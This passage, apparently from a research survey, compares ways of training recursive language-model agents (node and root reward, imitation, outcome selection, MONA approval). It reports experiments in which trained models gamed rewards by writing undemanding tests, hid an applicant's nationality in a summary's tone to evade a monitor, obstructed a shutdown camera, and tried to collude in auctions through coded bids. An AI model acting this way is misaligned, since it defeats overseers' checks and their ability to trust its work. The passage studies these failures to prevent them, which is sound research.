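Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem long before language models. Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) gives a small example. A robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one, and it loses a point for every move. The programmer divides the job into leaving the first room and then reaching the goal. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one.

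If the robot learns the first sub-task in isolation, it takes the nearest door, which from some squares is the lower one. Dietterich calls the result *recursively optimal*, meaning that each sub-task's behaviour is the best possible given how the sub-tasks below it behave. A *hierarchically optimal* robot gets the best total reward that the division into sub-tasks allows, so it may walk further to the upper door. Node reward selects for something like recursive optimality, and root reward for something like hierarchical optimality.

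Dietterich also shows how to fix this. If an exit by the upper door scores −2 and an exit by the lower door scores −6, a robot looking only at its own sub-task will choose the best route overall. But the programmer has to know those values beforehand, and MONA requires the same of its overseer. The benefit of recursive optimality is that a sub-task's solution does not depend on the job it is part of, so other jobs can reuse it.

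A badly chosen sub-goal can make the overall task fail even if every sub-task succeeds. Suppose the robot can also walk back west, and the second sub-task counts as finished when the robot reaches the goal *or leaves the right-hand room*. From most squares, the exit is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves. It then goes back and forth between the rooms forever, completing sub-tasks without reaching the goal.

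*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) proposed an even older scheme that made this separation a principle. Managers reward sub-managers for doing as they are told "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". The sub-managers need not understand their instructions at first. After learning, an instruction means whatever it leads the sub-manager to do. A language model starts with an ordinary understanding of "complain about delivery", but training can change this in the same way. If the score for a sub-task keeps favouring some other behaviour, the words will come to trigger that behaviour instead.

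In both schemes, the programmer fixed the set of sub-tasks. A recursive policy writes its own sub-tasks, so training has to reward both the choice of sub-tasks and the work on them.

### Paying a parent for its children's success

The most direct way to reward that choice is a bonus. Gandhi and colleagues allow each call *v* with children *C*(*v*) to receive

$$r_v = s_v+\frac{\lambda}{|C(v)|}\sum_{c\in C(v)}s_c$$

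where λ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus multiplies the parent's text, including its sub-questions, so it rewards asking things that the children can do.

The bonus is useful while a model is still learning to delegate, but it also favours easy sub-tasks over useful ones. Suppose one split gives the root an 80% chance of success, but its children succeed only half the time. A second split uses trivial sub-tasks that always succeed and gives the root a 65% chance. At λ = 0.4, the first split earns an average reward of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and the second earns 0.65 + 0.4 = 1.05. The second split earns more whenever λ is above 0.3, even though the root succeeds less often. Gandhi and colleagues used λ = 0.4 on one of their three benchmarks and no bonus on the others. Dividing by the number of children at least removes the incentive to create more of them, which became a problem when they tried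 rewarding each success.

The paper's stated objective implicitly includes a weaker form of the bonus, because it averages the scores of calls at every depth. The parent's text determines which sub-tasks exist, so an exact gradient would credit the parent with its children's scores even at λ = 0. The paper's estimator omits this term, apparently as a simplification, so a parent gains nothing from easy sub-tasks unless the designer turns the bonus on.

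Lyu and colleagues instead tie the reward for delegating to the root. Each act of delegation earns the fraction of the tree's leaves (calls with no children) that lie beneath it if the whole tree succeeds, and nothing if it fails. A root that gives three batches of letters to three children earns a third of a point for each. A root that passes all the letters to one child, which then makes the same three batches, earns a full point for that single delegation, although the extra layer does nothing. Lyu and colleagues intended the formula to reward delegations that carry a large share of the work. It does, but it also rewards delegations that only pass the work on.

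Lyu and colleagues were more cautious with the success criteria. The same weights produce both the criteria and the work, so training both on the task reward could let them adapt to each other, and scores could rise without the work improving. The researchers therefore run several attempts at one sub-task, have a program or an outside model decide which succeeded, and train the policy to write criteria that rank the successes above the failures. They acknowledge that the policy's scores could still diverge from real success.

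### When reward changes the split

All of these schemes except imitation can change how the model divides a question. The size of the change depends on how much better the new split works and on how strongly the trainer holds the model to its starting point.

Suppose there are two ways to split the pile of letters. Split A makes three batches of 30, as a person would, and leads to the right total 60% of the time. Split B groups the letters by a pattern of wording that no one can connect with delivery, so a person could not check it, but it leads to the right total 80% of the time. The starting policy learned from demonstrations, 5% of which used B because one demonstrator followed hunches.

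Trainers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's own outputs, multiplied by a strength β. The trained policy then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) equals the same constant. That gives *R*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) = constant, and therefore

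$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation. *Advantage Matching* (2026) shows that in a task with many decisions, the solution has the same form at each decision, with the value of everything after that decision in place of *R*.

In the choice between the splits, B has weight 0.05·exp(0.8/β) and A has weight 0.95·exp(0.6/β). Imitation does not depend on the success rates, so B stays at 5%.

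| Penalty strength β | Share of B under imitation | Under reward, B succeeds 80% and A 60% | Under reward, A succeeds 80% and B 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 28% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 74% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 99.9% | below 0.001% |

B overtakes A when β falls below about 0.068. With no penalty, the best policy always uses B. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy to settle on one outcome, and a penalty only counteracts this.

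In the last column, the person's way of splitting is also the more successful one, so reward causes no drift and even removes most of the hunches that imitation would have preserved. If the two splits worked equally well, B would stay at 5%. The formula therefore predicts that outcome training will favour the better split whether or not anyone can check it. Whether this makes delegation unreadable depends on whether the better splits tend to be uncheckable, which is an empirical question.

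These figures treat the two success rates as fixed, which is reasonable if the helpers are not learning. According to Gandhi and colleagues, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is trained this way, with reinforcement learning updating the root while the helpers stay at an older version. The gradient then contains only the root's term.

The result changes if training also improves the answers. Suppose every failure comes from text the model wrote itself, and one penalty covers the whole tree. For small β, the best policy keeps the trees that succeed and drops the rest, so each split keeps its original share of the successes. The probability of choosing a split and succeeding was originally 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for B and 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 for A, so B's share is 0.04/0.61, or about 6.6%, at all three values of β in the table. B loses its advantage once the model can get the right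 total from split A nearly every time.

Real training probably falls between the two cases, because a model can learn to avoid some of its errors and not others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to take the larger figures seriously. If the model cannot represent the ideal policy, training produces one of the imperfect policies it can represent. The paper shows that as β shrinks, any advantage in success rate eventually outweighs closeness to the starting policy, so a model that cannot make A reliable will end up with B.

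The same formula implies that node reward selects much harder than root reward among ways of splitting a task at the bottom of a large tree. Suppose a call far down the tree has the same two ways to split its small sub-task. The better split raises that call's success rate by 20 points but the root's by only 2, because the call's answer is one among many. At β = 0.05, root reward raises the better split's share from 5% to about 7%, while node reward raises it to 74%. Scoring each call separately removes the incentive to cover for other calls, but if the successful splits are ones that people cannot check, training on node reward will find them sooner.

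### What small and isolated contexts guarantee

Work by Yang and co-authors on the theory of recursive models bears on this in two ways. Their result that calls with small contexts can carry out exponentially long computations depends on splitting the computation in a particular way. To find what a computer's memory holds at one position after a given step, the model calls itself to get the relevant contents from the previous step, then applies the computer's rule to the results. Besides the input, each call needs to track only a step number and a position, and 20 binary digits are enough to number a million steps.

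In practice, the copies may answer the same question repeatedly unless something stores the replies. Yang and colleagues prove that, setting aside whatever its tools can compute, no system of this general kind can do more within the same space per call, even with a more elaborate controller.

The theorem is mixed evidence about oversight. Anyone could check a single call in this construction, given the replies it received, but they would learn almost nothing about the computation's purpose from a question about one memory position after step 90,000. The same difficulty arose for an HCH tree restricted to very short messages. The theorem also shows only what some setting of the model's parameters could do, not that training will find this split, or any split a person would choose.

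*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two learners that train on the same worked solutions. One reads the entire solution so far as a single long text, while the other reads only the *active frame*, which is the current sub-problem and the work done on it.

Isolation helps little on new problems that resemble the training problems. A model that reads the whole text can find the active frame and apply the same rule with a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters, so the usual bound on its error rate grows by only about a constant factor. Isolation helps more when the text around the active frame changes after training. Suppose that in every training pile the third batch contains as many complaints as the first. A model that sees the whole text can copy the first batch's count, which gives a wrong answer on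 piles where the two counts differ, while a fresh call that sees only the third batch has to read the letters.

The proof treats learning as a search for the shortest rule that fits the training data. Π(*z*) denotes the part of a full text *z* that lies in the active frame. Suppose the learner that reads the full text finds a fitting rule *f* that is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only Π(*z*). Then *f* must answer some sub-problem from the training data differently when that sub-problem appears alone. Otherwise, *f* would still fit all the data when applied to Π(*z*) instead of *z*, so it would itself be a fitting rule for the active frame, which contradicts the assumption that *f* is shorter than every such rule.

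Yang and colleagues tested this with small networks that evaluated nested arithmetic expressions. In one experiment, the final answer at first always matched a number that an earlier step had returned, and both the recursive model and the long-text model scored 100%. When the two numbers no longer matched, the recursive model scored 87.3% and the long-text model 7.0%. The long-text model copied the earlier number in 92.7% of its answers. Across six planted shortcuts, the recursive models scored between 86.0% and 99.7%, and the long-text models never exceeded 14.7%. These are toy tasks, but the results are good evidence that hiding irrelevant text prevents a real kind of failure.

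However, the guarantee depends on the labels, because the proof assumes that the correct output for a sub-problem depends only on what is in the active frame. Worked solutions from a solver meet that condition, and so would node reward from an exact checker, but root reward does not. If the call for letters 61–90 habitually misses a complaint, the report that earns the reward for letters 31–60 is 5, although nothing in those letters supports that count. Reinforcement can build this compensating error into the weights even though the other call's mistake is outside the middle call's frame.

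Isolation limits what a call sees, but the call's parent still chooses what to show it. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary.

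## Experiments that train by imitation or by approval of each step

The loan experiment is one of a few studies in which researchers trained a model by imitation, or by approval of single steps, and then measured what it had learned. None implements iterated amplification in full, with people deciding at every node how to divide the question. In the two that come closest to building a tree of questions, the researchers wrote a program to divide them.

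### Trees with a fixed way of splitting

Christiano and colleagues tested their 2018 scheme on five puzzles with known solutions. In one, the model is given a rule that shuffles the numbers 1 to 64 and must compute where a number ends up after *k* shuffles. The other four are to work through a chain of variable definitions, add up a function's values over a pattern of inputs, find the shortest route through a network, and find the label for a group of linked points.

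OpenAI explained at the time that using a person would have introduced complications, so a hand-written program took the overseer's place. If σ stands for one shuffle, the program's rule for the first puzzle was

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x)),\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma(\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x)))$$

To find where 5 goes after 40 shuffles, the program asks the model where 5 goes after 20. If the reply is 31, the program asks where 31 goes after another 20 and returns that answer. Correct answers to questions about a single shuffle come directly from the puzzle.

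Apart from such single facts, the model never trained on answers known to be correct. It still learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. The researchers needed to query the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, because a second model learned to copy the program's splits. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them, far more than any human expert could supply.

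Simple division was not enough for the route-finding puzzle, so the demonstrations include a small search. To find the first stop on the way from *x* to *y*, the program asks the model for a candidate. It then gets another, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of *x*, and keeps whichever seems closer to *y*. Saunders expected the people in an HCH tree to carry out this kind of search. The program determines how to compare the candidates, but the model estimates the distances.

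Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The results support the claim that imitation can help a model progress from easy questions to hard ones without an external reward. They do not test premise 1, that each call acts as a well-meaning person would, because no person took part.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper with Christiano as a co-author, did involve people. A fixed program cut a novel into passages short enough for GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

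The training combined imitation with approval. Hired workers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and a reward model learned to predict which they would prefer. Reinforcement learning raised the predicted score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Each summary was a separate episode, and no reward passed from one node to another. Premise 2, that a call gets no credit for effects beyond its own answer, therefore held throughout a real tree.

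The workers judged a summary only against the text directly beneath it, either a passage of the book or a set of earlier summaries, so they did not have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the data without the tree would have cost over 50 times as much per example. Anyone who doubted a statement in the final summary could trace it down through the tree to a passage. This is good evidence for premise 3, that an overseer can check the pieces, at least for a task where every piece has the same simple form.

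But a judge who sees only the level below cannot catch an error that started further down. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. If the summary one level up repeats the proposal, it is faithful to its input and can earn a high rating.

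For the final test, two workers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, but the average was well below that of the human summaries. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for the individual steps at any level. These ratings measure quality, not safety, but they show how premise 4 can fail, because calls that each satisfied their judge still produced a worse whole.

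Training on more of the tree did not help. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary directly above them did about as well on whole books as one trained on nodes throughout the tree. Among the largest models, the last one trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that errors compounded at each level and that each round of training changed the inputs to higher nodes. They asked whether longer episodes covering more of the tree would work better, and such episodes would be a step towards root reward. Later work by Zhang and colleagues dropped the fixed split and let the model decide how to divide the text. They class the book summariser among methods built for one task.

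### Copying only the work that succeeded

Both of those experiments had a way to judge a piece of work without using the final result. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when only the final result counts. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with solutions written out line by line. Their setup has no tree, because one model writes the whole solution and each line can draw on everything above it.

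One version of the model learned to imitate the human solutions, so people had chosen the steps. Another saw five worked examples and then chose its own steps. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the trainers kept those that reached the correct answer and trained the model to imitate them. They repeated this for up to five rounds. A third version started with the human solutions and then went through the same selection process. For each version, human raters checked the steps in 200 solutions that had reached the correct answer.

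| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with at least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating its own successful solutions | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, then its own successful ones | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The first two versions gave nearly the same share of correct answers, but the one trained on outcomes reached correct answers through wrong steps far more often. One of its solutions arrived at the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed about what counts as a wrong step. If both had to object, the rates fall to 7.9% for the version trained on outcomes and 4.8% for the other. If one objection was enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. The version trained on outcomes does worse either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

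The third version is the most relevant to recursive models, which usually begin with some human guidance about how to delegate. On this task, selecting on outcomes improved the model's answers. Its steps got slightly worse, but the change was not statistically significant, so the model kept most of what it had learned from people.

Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so selecting right answers also selects sound steps to some extent. They found a sign of this in a reward model trained only to predict whether a solution would end correctly. It agreed with people's judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Choosing solutions by this model's score instead of by the answer cut the rate of wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. Using the reward model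 to pick the best of many attempts at test time also lowered both rates. The researchers did not expect training on outcomes to produce good conduct as reliably where bad conduct is rewarded, for example where manipulating users raises satisfaction scores.

Uesato and colleagues also note that imitating work selected by its outcome "blurs together" with reinforcement learning. Take the earlier example of two ways to split the letters, and suppose that a model uses the uncheckable split B in 5% of its attempts and then learns to copy its successes. If A and B keep succeeding 60% and 80% of the time, the odds of choosing B grow by a factor of 0.8/0.6 in every round:

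$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^n$$

One round raises B's share from 5% to 6.6%. After five rounds it is 18%, and after twenty it is 94%. Copying successes once selects mildly on outcomes, but repeating it can almost completely replace a human way of working.

Zhang and colleagues applied one round of this to a recursive model. Their 8-billion-parameter model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, learned to act as a root by copying the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder attempted 750 long-document tasks three times each, with the small model answering the sub-calls. The researchers kept 1,072 of the 2,250 runs, discarding only those that scored exactly zero or ended after a single turn, so runs with partly correct answers could remain.

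Zhang and colleagues also removed turns that were too long for the small model and wrote a program to repair common formatting errors. In 16% of turns, for instance, Qwen3-Coder had misused the command for giving a final answer. They trained the small model on about 1,000 runs. Each turn by the root became a separate example, in which the model received the history so far and learned to imitate the root's next piece of text. They did not train it to imitate the text of the sub-calls. They reasoned that sub-calls are ordinary requests that a general-purpose model can already handle, and that the hard part is learning to manage them.

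The training took 48 hours on one high-end chip, or the equivalent spread over several. On four kinds of task unrelated to the training tasks, the trained model improved on the untrained model's score by a median of 28.3%, and its runs were more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. A small amount of imitation is evidently enough to teach useful habits of delegation. A second experiment, on a test called MRCRv2, used reinforcement learning on outcomes instead.

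This differs from imitative amplification because the filter judges a whole run by its final score. Every root turn in a surviving run becomes an example to copy, including turns that contributed nothing or were wrong. The filter would have kept the earlier run in which Qwen3-Coder stopped classifying a list about a third of the way through and still gave the right answer. This selection is weak, with only one round and such a low bar for success, but it already gives each turn credit for what came after it.

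The other difference is that the small model copies another model, not a person, so copying it closely does not guarantee premise 1. Qwen3-Coder, the model being copied, often wrote faulty code even in runs that ended correctly. The researchers could repair the formatting errors because they knew what correct formatting looked like. A habit of splitting questions badly would be much harder to find and remove by rule, and we can't tell from the reported gains in score and speed whether the small model learned one.

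### Approval without credit for what follows

MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues, provides the most direct experimental test of premise 2. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In situation *s*ᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* with the highest immediate reward plus discounted later reward:

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

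MONA replaces the sum with the overseer's forecast:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

*r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the forecast. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer beforehand. In practice, the trainers let the agent complete a run, split it into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and update the model as usual.

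The researchers built three environments in which a designer's reward could be gamed over several steps. Two of them used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed. A fixed copy of Gemini rated whether each test was correct, but was not told to consider whether the tests covered the problem. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it could solve the problems before training and would have had little to learn. Separate, thorough tests measured the code's quality.

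Under ordinary training, the measured reward climbed while the true quality of the code stayed poor. The model had learned to write undemanding tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The tests were already narrowing after 300 to 400 training steps, before the reward curves clearly showed the gaming, and the pattern was strong by about 500 steps. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward and higher on the thorough tests, although both models received the same reward at each step. Farquhar and colleagues report that both models tried gaming strategies during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

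In the loan task, the applicant's nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model trained in the ordinary way scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its decisions.

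The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushed blocks into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after the first block, but the agent could obstruct it and push in another. The measured reward gave a point for each block, while the true reward gave a point for the first and subtracted a point for the second.

| Environment | Measured reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|
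| Tests and code | Higher under ordinary training | Higher under MONA |
| Loans | Ordinary: above 0.4; MONA: about 0.4 | Ordinary: decisions depend on nationality; MONA: they do not |
| Blocks and camera, before a small charge per move | Ordinary: 2; MONA: 1 | Ordinary: 0; MONA: 1 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works only because its agent never finds the gaming strategy. In the grid, they started from an agent that always gamed the reward, and training with MONA removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch.

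An accident in the loan experiment supports the same conclusion. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. Ordinary training still produced summaries that conveyed nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, which kept it from discovering that easier option. The monitor's score therefore had little effect on the result, and MONA protected its model by giving the summaries no reward from the decisions that followed.

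All three environments are sequences of steps rather than call trees. The loan task still shares an important feature with a tree, because the call that decides sees only what the earlier call wrote, as a parent sees only its child's reply. Ordinary training on this task resembles root reward on a chain of two calls, and premise 2 mattered there. But the designers wrote both instructions, so neither call had to write a question for the other, and there were no siblings whose errors could cancel.

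Farquhar and colleagues also ran a test relevant to whether copies of a model might develop a private shorthand. They gave the loan summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with those of the trained model. Early in ordinary training, the two did about equally well, so any copy could pick up the hidden signal. Later the trained model did better than the untrained copy, whose decisions got worse, which suggests that the summaries were becoming specialised for the trained model. The comparison is not conclusive, because MONA's model also did much better than the untrained copy, with no hidden signal, by learning to make good decisions.

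The researchers also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried ways of coordinating, including hiding their spending limits in the size of their bids, but ended up bidding competitively under both kinds of training, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion. Farquhar and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes, which may also arise when training a whole call tree.

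Wu and colleagues trained their book summariser as a tree without passing reward between nodes, but they fixed the splits and did not test for gaming. Farquhar and colleagues did test for gaming in MONA, though not with a tree. An experiment that combined the two would let a model write its own sub-questions, have an overseer rate each one before the reply came back, and compare the result with that of training on root reward, using a task where the designers know the true score.

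### What approval costs and where it comes from

MONA's agents did better on the true measure in these environments because the measured reward was wrong. Where the measured reward is right, MONA reduces performance, a loss that Christiano had already accepted for approval-directed agents. For example, an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play the AlphaGo move that baffled expert commentators but proved excellent in the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

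Farquhar and colleagues prove that the method can at least improve on imitation. Suppose the overseer's own way of acting is π, and that she rates each action by the reward she would expect if she took over afterwards. Immediate reward plus approval is then *Q*_π(*s*, *a*), the standard symbol for the value of taking action *a* and following π from then on. The agent picks the action with the highest value, which cannot be worse than the one she would have picked herself:

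$$\max_a Q_\pi(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_\pi(s,\pi(s))$$

A standard theorem extends this from one step to the whole run. In the shop, the overseer would rate a proposed split by how likely she would be to get the right total from it. She can reward a split she might never have thought of, as long as she can see how to finish from there. Split B would get a low rating because no one can explain it, and the shop would lose B's higher success rate.

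The protection depends on keeping the overseer's judgement separate from the results. If the trainers recomputed the approval after every round from the rewards that the improved agent collected, they would be doing policy iteration, a standard method that ends with the policy that maximises the measured reward, including by gaming it. The trained model described earlier, which exploited a frozen copy's results, was a one-round version of this problem.

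Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval roughly by how much safety they preserve. In the safest case, the overseer approves only actions that would help her finish the job herself. Having her estimate how useful an action will be to the agent is somewhat riskier, and asking a more powerful forecaster is riskier still. Basing approval on a simulated outcome loses much of the safety benefit, and basing it on the real outcome is ordinary reinforcement learning.

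Iterated amplification falls in the middle of this list because its overseer relies on helpers who may understand more than she does. This reliance could cause problems if she used a prediction market. Traders who noticed the nationality hidden in the loan summaries would correctly forecast a high score, and an overseer who trusted the market price would reward the summaries without knowing why they worked.

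Approval in the experiments came from fixed language models or, in the grid, from a formula computed from the desired behaviour, rather than from people. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the formula to imitate a poor overseer, and the fully short-sighted agent then failed more often. Letting it optimise over several steps restored its performance, but the longer the horizon, the more often it gamed the reward. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without gaming, though a designer with no access to the true reward would have trouble finding them.

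In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a podcast interview from June 2025, Filan asked Lindner, a co-author of the method (MONA), why it had worked in the coding task, since a rater that scores only whether tests are correct should reward an undemanding test as much as a thorough one. Lindner answered that MONA at least gives the model no reason to move towards undemanding tests. He also thought the rater probably gave thorough tests higher scores without being told to, much as a person might find ten trivial tests odd. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Ordinary training used the same rater and still led to gaming, so cutting off later reward mattered, but the rater's preference for thorough tests may explain part of MONA's success.

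The loan summaries raise a similar question, because nothing rewarded the first step for including useful information. Lindner suggested that the applications were short and contained only five to ten relevant facts, so a model would include most of them anyway. A call that has to condense a thousand pages would not include most of the relevant facts by default. Approval would then have to depend on how useful the answer is to the parent call, as well as on whether it avoids a particular fault.

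Filan also described an overseer who can foresee that a plan will end in a high score but not that it gets there by bad means. If she foresaw less, she would not reward the plan, and if she foresaw more, she would reject it. Lindner agreed that this could happen with a prediction market but found it hard to think of other plausible cases. Filan suggested an AI system that sets up a company or another program to pursue a goal, where the overseer can check the stated goal but not how the new entity will pursue it. Delegating a sub-question raises the same problem, because an overseer who approves a clear sub-question may be unable to predict how the calls beneath it will produce the answer.

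MONA does not address gaming within a single step. In the coding task, models sometimes wrote code that recognised the expected tests instead of solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long code. Lindner argues that the limitation is acceptable because a person can oversee one step more easily than ten. The designer should therefore choose the longest step in which the model could not do irreparable harm. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour rather than its results after a day.

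MONA can be confused with weaker methods called "process supervision". According to Lindner, some people once used that term for something very close to MONA, but it now usually means scoring each step and still training the model to maximise the total. Uesato and colleagues tried a version that treated each line of a solution as a separate episode. Its rate of wrong steps was 3.8%, against 3.4% for the best version trained with a reward model that had learned from final answers, a difference well within the raters' disagreement. In school arithmetic, a model gains little by gaming one line to benefit another, so there was little reason to expect different results from the two kinds of training. In Farquhar and colleagues' environments, a model could gain from such gaming, and scoring every step did not prevent it as long as later rewards still counted.

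In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring, rather than MONA, for the agents of the time, and proposed MONA for systems that game their rewards in ways people can no longer detect. Lindner said in the interview that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them, partly because language models were still poor at long tasks when the work began. Lindner wanted to see the method tested on agents that people were actually trying to make good at a job, and on models that reason at length before answering. Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur, as an easier way to measure how much MONA reduces performance.

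## Experiments that train the whole call tree on outcomes

Lindner wanted to see approval-based training tested on agents that people were trying to make good at a job. Several groups have since built recursive agents of that kind, but they trained them mainly on results. They measured the agents' success rates, running times and costs, and none compared how the trained agents split up work with how a person would. The evidence about drift therefore comes from details the researchers reported for other reasons, such as the strategies the agents learned, the rewards that went wrong and the penalties they had to add.

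### How Recursive Agent Optimization trains a tree

RAO, a method from Gandhi and colleagues, scores each call on its own sub-task. The agent works in a Python session with an extra function, `launch_subagent`, which starts a new copy of the model on a given goal and returns the copy's result. The result can be any Python object, such as a number, a list or a passage of text. A parent can wait for one child's result before writing the next goal, or start several children at once. Children can start their own children until they reach a depth limit, and every copy has a fixed maximum number of steps.

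One training update works like this:

1. The model attempts each of 16 tasks eight times, which gives eight independent call trees per task.
2. Every call gets a success score between 0 and 1 for its own sub-task, either from a checking program or from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.
3. If the designers have turned on the delegation bonus, a parent also gets λ times the average score of its immediate children.
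4. From each call's reward, the trainer subtracts a baseline, the average reward of the roots in the other seven trees for the same task.
5. The trainer weights the calls so that every depth of the tree has the same total influence on the update.

In the shop example, suppose one root gets the total wrong even though its first child correctly reports 7 complaints. Three of the other seven trees get the total right, so the baseline is 3/7, or about 0.43. The child's text gets a coefficient of +0.57, and the root's text gets −0.43. Under root reward, both would get −0.43.

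For step 5, let *N* be the number of calls in the batch, *N*_d the number at depth *d*, and *D* the greatest depth. Each call at depth *d* gets the weight

$$w_d=\frac{N}{(D+1)\,N_d}$$

Eight trees, each with one root and three children, contain 32 calls in total. A root's weight is 32/(2 × 8) = 2 and a child's is 32/(2 × 24), or about 0.67. If each root had 100 children, a root would count 100 times as much as a child. The root makes the first split into sub-questions, so this weighting keeps the many small calls from outweighing it when the model learns to choose sub-questions.

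### What the trained agents did

Gandhi and colleagues compared RAO with ordinary reinforcement learning of a single agent on three benchmarks. TextCraft-Synth is an invented crafting game in which making an item may require first making its ingredients, and their ingredients in turn. The agents trained only on medium tasks, whose recipes are four to six levels deep. Oolong-Real asks questions about long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* sessions. DeepDive asks questions that require a chain of web searches.

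| Benchmark | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, all tasks | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks (7–9 levels) | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Oolong-Real | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The crafting game provides the fairest comparison, because the single agent could fit a whole task in its context. Giving it 25 attempts at each hard task did not close the gap with the recursive agent, since at least one attempt succeeded on only 48% of those tasks. On Oolong-Real, the single agent could not read a whole transcript, because the training service allowed 32,000 tokens of text and the shortest transcripts had about 55,000. It learned to search for keywords instead. The DeepDive test had only 50 questions, of which the recursive agent answered 20 and the single agent 12, so the true size of that gain is uncertain.

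The recursive agents' call trees varied with the task. In the crafting game, deeper recipes led to deeper trees, and the agent went beyond the six levels allowed in training when a hard task needed more. On Oolong-Real, nearly every successful run had a single layer of children, each reading one section of the transcript. On DeepDive, the trees averaged 2.9 levels on questions that both agents solved and 4 on those that only the recursive agent solved. The agent ran 83.9% of its calls concurrently in the crafting game, where many ingredients do not depend on each other, but only 1.6% on DeepDive, where each search usually depends on the previous result.

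Training moved towards these strategies unevenly. Between about steps 40 and 80 on Oolong-Real, the agent started printing the whole transcript at the root, which used up its context. It then went back to dividing the transcript among children. The reward could correct this habit because the habit lowered the score, but it would not have discouraged a change that didn't affect the score.

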